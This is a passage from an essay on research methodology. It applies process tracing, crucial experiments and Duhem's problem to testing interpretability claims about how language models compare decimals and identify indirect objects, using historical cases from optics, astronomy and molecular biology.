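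A cherry-picked illustration is an example that a researcher selects after seeing the results because it fits the claim. Suppose the model happens to choose 9.8 over 9.35, as V predicts and R does not. A paper defending V would be cherry-picking if it printed this answer and left out the model's answer for 9.9 and 9.11. The same question would have been a fair test if the researcher had committed to it in advance. Van Evera calls cherry-picking "arguing by example". He accepts examples as evidence only if they at least roughly represent the relevant data, or if the researcher examines one in enough detail to make it a case study.

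### Hoops, smoking guns and straws

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as the outbreak of a war, without a large sample to average over. Process tracing is their method for testing such explanations against evidence from within the event, including documents and interviews. Van Evera rates each test by two properties of the prediction. A prediction is certain to the extent that its failure would show the theory to be wrong, and unique to the extent that no other known theory makes it. He distinguishes four kinds of test:

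- **Hoop test** (certain but not unique). Someone who was out of the state on the day of a murder is innocent, but being in the state does not make anyone guilty.
- **Smoking-gun test** (unique but not certain). A suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shooting is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too.
- **Doubly decisive test** (both). A security camera that films bank robbers' faces can convict a suspect or clear them.
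- **Straw in the wind** (neither). The result favours one side slightly. Van Evera says that most predictions in political science are of this kind.

The same evidence can provide different kinds of test depending on what the investigator assumes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is found with a shattered skull. One suspect is a timid man. If timid people never commit savage murders, he fails a hoop test and Holmes can rule him out. If they occasionally do, his timidity provides only a straw-in-the-wind test.

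Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, handles these differences of degree with probabilities. He had earlier described passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient, but he withdrew those terms because evidence never makes an explanation completely certain. In his example of a smoking-gun test, an explanation starts with a 40% chance of being true. The evidence would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Finding it raises the probability to

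$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.05} = 0.73$$

while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 0.36.

The same calculation works for decimals. Suppose a model following either V or R slips 5% of the time, giving the answer the other account predicts. A researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that V is true and a 40% chance that R is. When the model chooses 9.11 over 9.9, the probability of V falls to 7% and that of R rises to 93%. Its answer to "9.8 or 9.3?" would have left both probabilities unchanged. If the slip rate were 40%, choosing 9.11 would reduce V only to 50%, so the case would be closer to a straw in the wind.

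An anomaly is a hoop test for a claim that predicts normal behaviour, such as V, which fails it. For a claim that predicts the anomaly, it is closer to a smoking-gun test, because the model's usual performance gives no reason to expect that output. The evidence is weaker if other mechanisms would produce the same output.

An answer of 9.11 can count heavily against V without establishing R. V and R make contradictory predictions about 9.9 and 9.11, but R's prediction is not unique, because a model that always preferred the longer decimal would also choose 9.11. Rohlfing (2014) argues that the standard reading of doubly decisive tests confuses contradictory predictions with unique ones, and this case may look doubly decisive for the same reason.

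### Crucial cases

Political scientists also use an older method, the crucial case, which Harry Eckstein proposed in 1975. As Levy explains it, a crucial case is one where a theory is either least likely to hold, so that success counts strongly for it, or most likely to hold, so that failure counts strongly against it. Levy calls it the "Sinatra inference" to reason that a theory that holds in a least-likely case can hold anywhere, after Sinatra's line about making it in New York.

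Levy's example is Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison treated the crisis as a most-likely case for the theory that a government acts as a single rational decision-maker, and as a least-likely case for theories based on organisational routines and internal politics. The evidence contradicted many of the first theory's predictions and fitted the other theories. Levy thinks the same finding in a study of budgeting would have surprised nobody.

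Critics doubt that researchers can identify such cases reliably. Hertog describes the older grounds for calling a case least or most likely as "relatively hazy". Gerring compares the problem to a high-jump contest. Every athlete fails with the bar at three metres and clears it at one metre, so neither height shows who jumps better. A separate concern is Arend Lijphart's view, cited in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, that researchers should not necessarily accept or reject a theory on the basis of one case.

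Van Evera adds that a least-likely case can be unfair if it lacks the conditions the theory requires, because failure then refutes a claim that isn't part of the theory. Testing V on software versions would be unfair in this way, because version 9.11 normally comes after version 9.9. Context can affect models too. 16x Eval, a software company's blog, reports that newer models answer the decimal question correctly but may treat version numbers as decimals, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. According to a blog post by Rohlfing, Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen make the more radical criticism that most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense in the study of mechanisms.

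Designated cases avoid the vaguest step in Eckstein's method, which is judging how favourable a case is to a theory, because researchers can work out what V and R each predict for a given pair of numbers. Lijphart's caution still applies, since one answer might be a slip.

### A thousand prompts or ten cases

Suppose the researcher tests V on 1,000 pairs of decimals and accepts it if it predicts at least 95% of the model's answers. V and R disagree on 20 of the pairs (2%). Suppose R is true, except that the model gives the right answer to 5% of the disputed pairs, perhaps because it memorised them in training. On the other 980 pairs, the model gives the answer that both accounts predict. V is therefore false but passes every time, with a score of at least 98% and about 98.1% on average.

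V would score lower if the model also made unrelated errors on ordinary pairs, but the test would still be poor. If the model departed from R on a random 5% of all 1,000 pairs, V would average 93.2% and almost always fail, but R would average only 95%, so the researcher would reject the correct account nearly half the time. Comparing the scores of V and R would work better than using a fixed pass mark, although the whole difference between them would come from the 20 disputed pairs.

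The researcher could instead choose ten disputed pairs and require V to predict all ten answers. If R is true, V passes only if the model slips ten times. With independent slips, the probability is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in ten trillion. Ten well-chosen pairs can therefore expose a false claim that 1,000 ordinary ones let through.

However, requiring ten correct predictions out of ten would often reject a true claim. If V were true but the model mistakenly gave the answer R predicts 5% of the time, V would predict all ten answers only 60% of the time. Allowing two misses raises this to 99%, and a false V would still pass fewer than two times in a billion. Researchers should set such an allowance when they agree on what will count as failure.

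### When the cases are not independent

Multiplying 0.05 by itself ten times assumes that slips on different pairs are independent. Sandoval's finding about formats suggests how this assumption could fail. Suppose the researcher puts all ten questions in the same format, and there is a 5% chance that this format leads the model to answer every such question correctly. If nothing else causes slips, the model slips on all ten pairs or on none, so a false V passes with probability 0.05, the same as with a single case.

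| Causes of slips across the ten cases | Chance that a false V passes all ten |
|---|---|
| One cause shared by all ten | 1 in 20 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own cause | 1 in 400 |
| Five groups of two, each with its own cause | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Ten independent causes | 1 in 10 trillion |

Even an unlikely shared cause limits how much adding cases can help. If there is a 1% chance that something makes the model answer all pairs of this kind correctly, a false V has at least a 1% chance of passing, whether the researcher uses ten pairs or a thousand.

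Bennett makes the same point about historical evidence. If one document wholly determines the contents of another, the second adds no evidence. Even independent evidence adds less each time it bears on the same alternative explanation. For decimals, four questions that differ in format, wording and number of digits may therefore test V better than forty versions of "9.9 or 9.11?" Researchers can also check whether the anomaly persists through such changes. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, when gemini-3.7-flash wrote its answers in words, 31 of its 62 errors were exactly 100 too low. When it put spaces between the digits, 42 of 58 were, so the pattern did not depend on one way of writing the number.

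### Choosing the rival

Adding more cases does not help separate a claim from a rival that predicts the same outputs. The blog post about Gemma-2-2B-IT reports signs that the model relies partly on the length of a decimal, which suggests a third account, that the model picks whichever number has more digits after the point. The longer string of digits is always the larger whole number unless it begins with a zero, so without leading zeros this account and R agree on every pair of unequal length.

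| Question | V: by value | R: digits as whole numbers | Longer decimal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 or 9.3? | 9.8 | 9.8 | No prediction |
| 9.9 or 9.11? | 9.9 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 9.9 or 9.05? | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.05 |

The researcher needs some pairs like 9.9 and 9.11 to test V against both R and the length account, and some with a leading zero, like 9.9 and 9.05, to tell those two rivals apart. Ten pairs of the first kind could refute V but could not show which rival was right. Ten of the second kind could refute the length account, but V would pass them even if R were true.

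In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) builds a statistical test on a similar principle. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a named outcome it should not be predicting. In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race, so checking only gender would have given no warning about race.

Both named accounts may also be partly right. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six language models to judge how similar the two numbers in a pair were. Their judgments reflected both numerical distance and string edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. A model that mixes procedures in this way might answer as R predicts on six of the ten disputed pairs and as V predicts on four. With independent slips at a rate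 of 5%, that split would have a probability of about 0.001 if R were true and 0.000003 if V were true. The researcher should then doubt both accounts, even though R predicted more of the answers.

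## Crucial experiments and Duhem's objection

Researchers who test a claim on an input where a rival claim predicts a different result are using an idea that the English philosopher Francis Bacon described in his *Novum Organum* of 1620. He called such a test an *instantia crucis*, or instance of the cross, after the signposts that stand where roads divide. In one example, he considered whether heavy things fall because of their own nature or because the mass of the Earth attracts them. He proposed taking two clocks that keep the same time, one driven by weights and the other by a spring, and carrying the weight-driven one up a tall steeple and then down a deep mine. He reasoned that this clock should run slow on the steeple and fast in the mine if the Earth attracts the weights, but should keep time with the spring-driven clock if they fall by their own nature.

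Robert Hooke coined the phrase *experimentum crucis*, or crucial experiment, and Isaac Newton made it famous by applying it to one of his prism experiments. It came to mean an experiment that decides between two theories because they predict opposite results. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on physical theory, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physics has no such experiments. If he was right, a designated case cannot by itself settle a dispute between two mechanisms either.

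### A bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition run by the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He showed from Fresnel's mathematics that if a small round disc stands between a point of light and a screen, the centre of its shadow should be almost as bright as if the disc were not there. Every point on the disc's rim is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves from all round the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought this result absurd, since particles travelling in straight lines would leave the centre dark.

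François Arago, another of the judges, tried the experiment with a metal disc about 2 millimetres across and saw the spot. Fresnel won the prize. The prediction was risky in Popper's sense, since Fresnel had not designed his theory to produce the spot and Poisson expected it not to appear. But the particle theory survived. Newton's followers already assumed that the edges of objects exert forces on passing light, so they had some room to adjust their theory. Twenty years later Arago was still looking for an experiment that would decide between the two theories.

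### The speed of light in water

In December 1838, Arago announced a plan to compare the speed of light in air with its speed in water. He promised that the result would decide "unequivocally" whether light consists of particles or waves. Léon Foucault carried out the experiment in April 1850. *De l'impossibilité de l'expérience cruciale en physique* (Morizot, 2023) traces its history.

The two theories disagreed about speed because they explained refraction differently. Light that enters water at an angle bends towards the perpendicular. If it makes an angle *i* with the perpendicular in air and *r* in water, the ratio sin *i* / sin *r* is about 1.33 at every angle. In Newton's theory, the water attracts the particles of light as they reach the surface. This force acts at right angles to the surface, so it does not change the particles' speed along the surface:

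$$v_{\text{air}} \sin i = v_{\text{water}} \sin r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{v_{\text{water}}}{v_{\text{air}}} = \frac{\sin i}{\sin r} \approx 1.33$$

Light should therefore travel about a third faster in water than in air. In the wave theory, a wave turns because the part that enters the water first slows down before the rest. The ratio of the speed in water to the speed in air is then sin *r* / sin *i*, or about 0.75, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water.

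Foucault only had to find out whether light travels faster in air or in water. He reflected light from a spinning mirror to a fixed mirror and back. The spinning mirror turned slightly while the light was away, so the returning light landed to one side, and a longer trip shifted it further. Light that had passed through a tube of water made a greenish spot, which landed further over than the colourless spot made by light that had passed only through air. This meant that light is slower in water.

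Foucault concluded that the particle theory of light, which physicists called the "system of emission", was incompatible with the facts. Morizot points out that this conclusion was more cautious than Arago's promise to establish what light is.

### An unseen planet

Astronomers faced a similar choice over Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star, and no single orbit fitted both the old and the new observations. By the 1840s the planet was further from its predicted position than ever. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, reviews the explanations that astronomers considered:

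- The old observations were inaccurate. But the modern ones soon departed from the predictions too.
- A comet had hit Uranus around 1781. This would have changed the orbit once, whereas the discrepancy kept changing.
- Uranus was moving through a resisting medium or had a massive moon. Neither fitted more than a century of data.
- Newton's law of gravity failed at such distances from the sun.
- An unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

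The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law, so he used the deviations to work out where a planet causing them would be. He sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune, which appeared as a star missing from their chart and had moved by the next night. The coordinates in Krajnović's account put it 59 arcminutes (about one degree) from the predicted place, while *Game of Orbits* (2018) gives Le Verrier's own later figure of about 52 arcminutes.

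However, Le Verrier took his first estimate of the planet's distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, and that estimate was wrong. His final orbit had an average distance from the sun of 36 times the Earth's and a period of 217 years. The true figures are 30 and 165. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident", which was too harsh, because the elongated orbit Le Verrier had fitted to the deviations of Uranus passed close to the real planet in the 1840s. Galle's observation was strong evidence that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, but not that Le Verrier had calculated its orbit correctly.

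The original prediction for Uranus depended on Newton's law and on the assumption that astronomers knew of every body large enough to matter. Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption. The same move failed for Mercury because the law was wrong.

### Duhem's two arguments

Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, sets out the reasoning that Duhem attacked. There are two hypotheses, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and a possible result *e*:

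1. Either *H*₁ or *H*₂ is true.
2. If *H*₁ is true, *e* will occur.
3. If *H*₂ is true, *e* will not occur.
4. *e* occurs.
5. Therefore *H*₂ is false (from 3 and 4).
6. Therefore *H*₁ is true (from 1 and 5).

The logic is valid, but Duhem rejected steps 3 and 1.

His objection to step 3 is that a hypothesis does not predict anything by itself. Physicists derive the prediction from *H*₂ together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ about the objects, the instruments and the conditions. When the prediction fails, all they can deduce is

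$$\text{not } (H_2 \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \ldots \text{ and } A_n)$$

At least one of these statements is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. In Foucault's case, *H*₂ is the hypothesis that light consists of particles. The auxiliaries include the assumptions that water attracts these particles and that the particles obey Newton's laws of motion. Duhem concluded that Foucault had refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, and that physicists could have built another particle theory that agreed with the result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

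Morizot supports this with the history of optics before 1800. Each of the four main views of what light is had at least one supporter who thought light passed through water faster, or more easily, and at least one who thought the opposite.

| View of light | Faster or easier in water | Slower in water |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Descartes | Hobbes |
| Something that takes the easiest path | Leibniz | Fermat |
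| Vibration | Hooke | Huygens |
| Projectiles | Newton | Barrow |

The prediction therefore depended less on what light is than on how each writer thought light interacts with matter. By Arago's time, only Newton's version of the particle theory had much support, so its prediction looked like a consequence of any particle theory.

Rescuing a hypothesis can be harder than Duhem's argument suggests. Morizot describes a 1927 proposal by Alexander Wood that friction slows light particles along the water's surface while their speed at right angles to it stays the same. This auxiliary assumption makes light slower in water, as Foucault found, but it also implies that the ratio of the cosines of the angles of incidence and refraction is constant. That conflicts with experiments that had long since established that the ratio of the sines is constant.

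Duhem's objection to step 1 is that the two hypotheses may both be false. Physicists can never be sure that they have thought of every hypothesis, whereas two contradictory theorems in geometry leave no third possibility. Arago assumed that light must be either particles or waves in a mechanical medium, but James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could be an electrical disturbance. Even if Foucault had refuted every particle theory, he would not have proved that light was waves in a mechanical medium.

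### What a crucial experiment can still do

Weber considers both arguments correct, but notes that Duhem allowed scientists to use only deduction. An experiment might give good reason to prefer one hypothesis without proving it. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) accordingly defines a crucial experiment as one that confirms one of the hypotheses under test and refutes the others, whether or not it settles the question for good. Cassini (2015) adds that scientists can describe such a result in terms that do not depend on either theory. For example, supporters of the particle and wave theories could agree about where Foucault's greenish spot was.

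The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists recognise crucial experiments only in hindsight. In a 1970 essay he imagined an astronomer who finds a planet straying from the path Newton's theory predicts and blames an unseen planet. When a larger telescope does not find one, the astronomer says a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. The astronomer never counts these results against Newton's theory. Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect a theory in this way as long as the research built on it keeps predicting new facts. In his view, scientists call one of the old anomalies a refutation only after a rival has done better for some time.

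This is plausible for Newtonian physics, which had a long record of success to set against a few anomalies. A new claim about 26 attention heads has no such record, and researchers lose little by dropping or revising it, so they have less reason to wait for hindsight.

#### The Meselson–Stahl experiment

Weber defends crucial experiments with an example from biology. After James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA is a double helix, biologists considered three ways a cell might copy it. On the semi-conservative hypothesis, which Watson and Crick favoured, the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. On the conservative hypothesis, the original molecule stays whole and the copy is entirely new. On the dispersive hypothesis, every molecule contains a mixture of old and new pieces.

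In 1957 Matthew Meselson and Frank Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, which made the bacterial DNA unusually dense. They then moved the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen and took samples as the cells multiplied. To compare densities, they spun the DNA for hours in a salt solution that became denser towards the bottom of the tube. The DNA collected in bands where its density matched the solution's.

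| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |
| Observed | A half-heavy band | A half-heavy band and a light band |

The result matches only the first row, but Duhem's problem remains. Meselson and Stahl had to assume that each band consisted of single DNA molecules. If heavy and light molecules had joined end to end, the conservative hypothesis could also have produced a half-heavy band. They could not rule this out in 1957, and their paper did not claim to have established the semi-conservative hypothesis. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the half-heavy DNA into shorter pieces with sound waves and found that its density did not change, whereas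 molecules joined end to end should have separated into heavy and light pieces.

Weber argues that the experiment was already strong evidence in 1957. The semi-conservative hypothesis, together with what was known about the apparatus, could explain the bands. The conservative hypothesis could explain them only if molecules stuck together, and nothing in it gave a reason to expect that. He thinks scientists can infer a hypothesis and its untested auxiliaries together if the combination explains the data and its competitors do not. He concedes that the three hypotheses did not exhaust the possibilities, since a cell might destroy the original molecule and build two new ones, but chemistry and the structure of DNA had left very few serious candidates.

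He also thinks Mayo's theory of severity cannot account for the case. Someone could always explain away Rolfe's result too, perhaps by supposing that chemical links between the molecules had survived the sound waves. If severity required researchers to exclude every possible error, no test would be severe.

#### Testing auxiliaries separately

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, had already offered a way to stop this regress. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a living patient from symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece. Mayo replies that doctors can still test for a particular condition, such as strep throat, without listing every other illness that might cause the symptoms. Scientists can likewise test one auxiliary at a time. Anyone who blames an auxiliary for a failed prediction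 must produce evidence that it was at fault, so the mere possibility of surviving chemical links would not invalidate Rolfe's result.

Her examples come from the 1919 eclipse. One proposal for saving Newton's theory was that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent starlight like a lens. Critics calculated that this would have required a large fall in temperature, which observers had not recorded. Another attempt to explain away evidence succeeded. One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, showed about half the displacement that Einstein predicted, which agreed with Newton. Arthur Eddington and others rejected them because the telescope had gone badly out of focus, apparently after the sun's heat distorted a mirror. Their evidence did not depend on whether Einstein was right. The observers had noted the change of focus when they developed the plates, and an error of that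 kind could easily be as large as the effect they were measuring.

Bayesians offer a different solution, in which the blame falls mainly on whichever statement was less credible to begin with. Mayo discusses an example by Jon Dorling. Let *H* be Newton's theory and *A* the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to affect the moon's motion noticeably. Together they predict the wrong acceleration for the moon. Suppose an astronomer starts with a probability of 0.9 for *H* and 0.6 for *A*, and treats them as independent. The observed acceleration *e′* is impossible if both are true. It has some very small probability *ε* if *A* is true and *H* is false, and a probability of 50*ε* if *A* is false. Then

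$$P(e') = 0.9(0.4 \times 50\varepsilon) + 0.1(0.6\varepsilon + 0.4 \times 50\varepsilon) = 20.06\varepsilon$$

$$P(H \mid e') = \frac{18\varepsilon}{20.06\varepsilon} = 0.897, \qquad P(A \mid e') = \frac{0.06\varepsilon}{20.06\varepsilon} = 0.003$$

On this calculation, Newton's theory remains almost as probable as before and the auxiliary is almost certainly false. Mayo objects that swapping the numbers for *H* and *A* would put the blame on Newton's theory instead. Astronomers can use the calculation to work out what to believe given their starting opinions, but they have to investigate tidal friction to find out whether it is strong enough.

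Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, similarly conclude from a survey of proposed solutions that we cannot tell from logic alone which assumption is to blame for a failed prediction, but often can with further information about the system.

### Auxiliary assumptions in a circuit test

Suppose the full GPT-2 small model gives "John" on a designated prompt, but the indirect object circuit gives "Mary" when the rest of the model is ablated. The prediction that the two would match also depended on how the researchers ablated the other components, how they worded the prompt, which answers they compared and what they counted as a component. A defender of the circuit could blame any of these choices for the mismatch, but researchers can check each one separately.

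Zhang and colleagues scored the published circuit under three ablation rules. Its faithfulness was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation, and the share of the model's errors that it reproduced also changed. The substitute values might therefore have caused the failure. Researchers could test this by replacing them with other constants, chosen on other prompts because a constant tuned to this one could produce almost any answer. If "John" returns, the original substitutes were probably at fault. If it returns only when the omitted heads regain their activations from this prompt, those heads carry information that the circuit lacks, and the claim is at fault. More generally, Vilas and colleagues suggest testing a method on systems whose design is known, to see whether it can expose a false account of them.

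Zhang and colleagues used the usual 15 prompt templates, with the two names in either order. The model's answer to one prompt may depend on incidental wording unrelated to the mechanism under test. Researchers can check this by running the full model, without ablation, on reworded prompts. If the model answers "John" only with one verb or one order of names, they should investigate that feature before attributing the answer to the circuit.

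For indirect object identification, Zhang and colleagues compared the logits of only the two candidate names. A model that ranks "the" above both names would not produce "John", even if it ranks "John" above "Mary". Researchers can check for this in the full model's ranking of its whole vocabulary. The problem is more serious in arithmetic. For subtraction, the candidates were the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and Zhang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1 8B because the other models they used split numbers into separate digits, so many answers were not single tokens.

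The published circuit is made of whole attention heads, while two automatically discovered circuits for the same task are made of 402 and 6,498 connections. A single head might send useful information to one later head and misleading information to another, and a circuit made of whole heads has to keep both connections or neither. Researchers can test for this in the full model by replacing the head's output along one connection at a time. If the connections have opposite effects, whole heads are too coarse a unit for the claim.

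Interpretability researchers are in some ways closer to Duhem's watchmaker than to his doctor, because they can change any part of a model and rerun it on exactly the same input. But a model's parts are less independent than a watch's. Removing one can change what the others do, as happened with the backup name movers.

These checks are best done before anyone runs the designated case, when nobody knows which result they would need to explain away. Researchers should also use the same settings for the claim and its rival. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes a similar practice in the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists compared hypotheses under the same auxiliary assumptions and had tested each assumption under several conditions.

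None of this answers Duhem's second argument, that both accounts may be wrong. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), incompatible explanations that fit all the available evidence are a pervasive problem in interpretability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the possibility that some mechanistic explanations will always be underdetermined in this way. Its experiments used toy networks, and large models may behave differently, but that would need to be shown.

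Knowledge of a model's architecture can at least narrow the set of possible explanations, as chemistry did for DNA. For example, MLPs cannot move information between token positions, so no account based on MLPs alone can explain how GPT-2 small identifies the repeated name.

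## Whether an anomaly already known can test an explanation

Researchers usually know about an anomaly before they try to explain it. For example, someone notices that a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and researchers then look for the mechanism. They can shape the explanation to fit the anomaly, perhaps without meaning to, so a false explanation may fit as well as a true one. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a known fact can test a theory, and a standard example is Mercury's orbit.

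### Mercury and Vulcan

The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun, its perihelion, slowly moves round the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this advance per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier found that the perihelion was advancing slightly faster than it should under Newton's theory. The excess is about 43 arcseconds per century.

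Le Verrier tried the explanation that had worked for Uranus and proposed an unseen planet, or a belt of asteroids, inside Mercury's orbit. That December an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him to report seeing a black dot cross the sun in March. Le Verrier questioned him in person, and in January 1860 he announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan, which he calculated orbited the sun in just under 20 days. However, Emmanuel Liais, who said he was watching the sun from Brazil at the same moment with a stronger telescope, had seen nothing. Le Verrier predicted further crossings and adjusted the orbit when they did not happen. Two experienced astronomers reported unknown objects near the sun during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave did not match. In 1908, after photographing three eclipses, astronomers from the Lick Observatory declared the search over. Others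 had suggested dust near the sun, but according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury*, careful searches found no sign of it.

Albert Einstein derived the excess from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, in a paper of 18 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper and correct its misprints. The extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

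$$\varepsilon = \frac{24\pi^3 a^2}{T^2 c^2 (1 - e^2)}$$

where *a* is half the length of the orbit's long axis, *T* is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit, *e* measures how elongated the orbit is, and *c* is the speed of light. Scientists had already measured all four for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. The observed figure Einstein used was 45, give or take 5.

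### Only predictions made in advance

On the strictest view, evidence supports a theory only if the theory predicted it before anyone observed it. This rule prevents tailoring, because nobody can shape a theory to fit a result that does not yet exist.

On the strict view, only results unknown when a theory was proposed can support it. This has an odd consequence for Mercury. Einstein's 1915 paper on the planet's orbit also predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by up to 1.7 arcseconds, which nobody had yet measured. The bending of starlight could therefore support general relativity, but the excess precession of Mercury's orbit could not, although Einstein derived both from the same equations. If astronomers had first measured the excess in 1916, it would have counted, with no change to the theory or the derivation. The strict view would also rule out Newton's argument for universal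 gravitation, which relied on laws of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler had published decades earlier.

### Evidence not used to build the theory

The philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed judging whether a fact is novel for a theory by how the theorist used it rather than when people learned it. Zahar wrote in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory was designed to solve. Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the fact to settle some part of the theory, such as the value of an adjustable quantity. Evidence that passes this kind of test is called use-novel.

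Mercury's excess was not use-novel for Vulcan, because Le Verrier inferred the planet from the excess, and a heavier or lighter planet would have explained a larger or smaller one. Weinstein (2022) reports in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* that Einstein, by contrast, told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived the motion without "any guiding hypotheses".

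But Einstein had Mercury in mind for years. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* traces his interest to a 1907 letter. Weinstein adds that in this letter he hoped his theory of gravity would explain the anomaly. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the excess from an earlier version of the theory, the *Entwurf* (draft) theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a mass for the sun that was ten times too large and the formula squares it. With the right mass, the answer was 18. They looked for other effects that might account for the missing 25 or so, but the effect of the sun's rotation, for instance, was far too small and in the wrong direction.

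Einstein kept the *Entwurf* theory for two more years. When he gave it up, he listed the figure of 18 among his reasons in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld. His main reason may have been his discovery that the theory could not handle rotation as he wanted. Weinstein argues that Einstein saw the two problems as connected because he had used the same method of approximation for both.

Mercury's excess precession is doubtful evidence for general relativity on Zahar's definition, because explaining it was one of Einstein's aims. It is good evidence on Worrall's definition, because Einstein did not use it to set any quantity in the final theory. The anomaly seems to have helped Einstein reject one theory but not build the next, and neither definition deals well with that.

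### Whether a false theory would have fitted anyway

In her 1991 paper "Novel evidence and severe tests", Mayo argues that using evidence to build a hypothesis weakens the test only when it makes a good fit likely even if the hypothesis is false. In one of her examples, a teacher works out a class's average score from its test scores. The teacher has built the claim entirely from the data, but could hardly have arrived at it if it were false.

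Le Verrier could choose the mass and distance of the proposed planet Vulcan to fit Mercury's orbit, whether or not Vulcan existed. The fit was therefore a test of near-zero severity. Vulcan's existence also implied things he had not used to choose those values, such as regular crossings of the sun, and these predictions failed.

How strongly Mercury's orbit supports general relativity depends partly on how many theories Einstein tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a false theory of gravity is equally likely to give Mercury any excess from 0 to 100 arcseconds. It has a 10% chance of landing between 40 and 50, the range Einstein took from the astronomers. If a physicist tries three false theories, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With fifty, it is 99.5%. Einstein seems to have tried a number much closer to three. The surviving notes contain calculations for two earlier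 theories, the *Entwurf* theory and a rival by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. Besso did the calculation for Nordström's theory. Einstein also had little freedom in choosing equations, since they had to conserve energy and reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

His formula gave 4 arcseconds for the Earth and 1 for Mars, while astronomers had reported 11 and 9. He gave these discrepancies little weight because both orbits are nearly circular, which makes the perihelion hard to locate. That reason did not depend on his theory, and the astronomers' error estimates supported it.

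Janssen and Renn think Einstein was right to keep the *Entwurf* theory in 1913. They argue that a result of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted it, but 18 out of 43 was merely disappointing. They add that if missing by more than half was no great problem, an exact match seems less important. This is a fair criticism of the 1913 test, which had no agreed standard for failure. It is less damaging to the 1915 result, because a false theory's chance of matching the anomaly to within five arcseconds does not depend on how Einstein would have reacted to a miss. His reaction would matter if he had kept trying theories until one succeeded and reported only that one.

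Mayo's criterion handles both cases better than a rule based on when a result became known or whether it was used to build the explanation. Its drawback is that readers need to know how many attempts a researcher made. In Einstein's case, this emerged only when Besso's family shared the manuscript decades later.

### The problem of old evidence

Known facts also cause trouble for Bayesians, as the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory *T* given evidence *e* is

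$$P(T \mid e) = \frac{P(T)\,P(e \mid T)}{P(e)}$$

By 1915 Einstein was already certain of the excess advance of Mercury's perihelion, so *P(e)* was 1, and so was *P(e | T)*. The right-hand side of Bayes' theorem then reduces to *P(T)*, so the evidence does not change the theory's probability. Glymour called it absurd that old evidence could not confirm a new theory.

Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, replied that physicists did learn something in 1915. They already knew about Mercury's orbit, but not how it was related to Einstein's theory. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a 20% chance before seeing the calculation, and thinks a true theory would yield the right excess 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. When the calculation yields 43, the probability rises to

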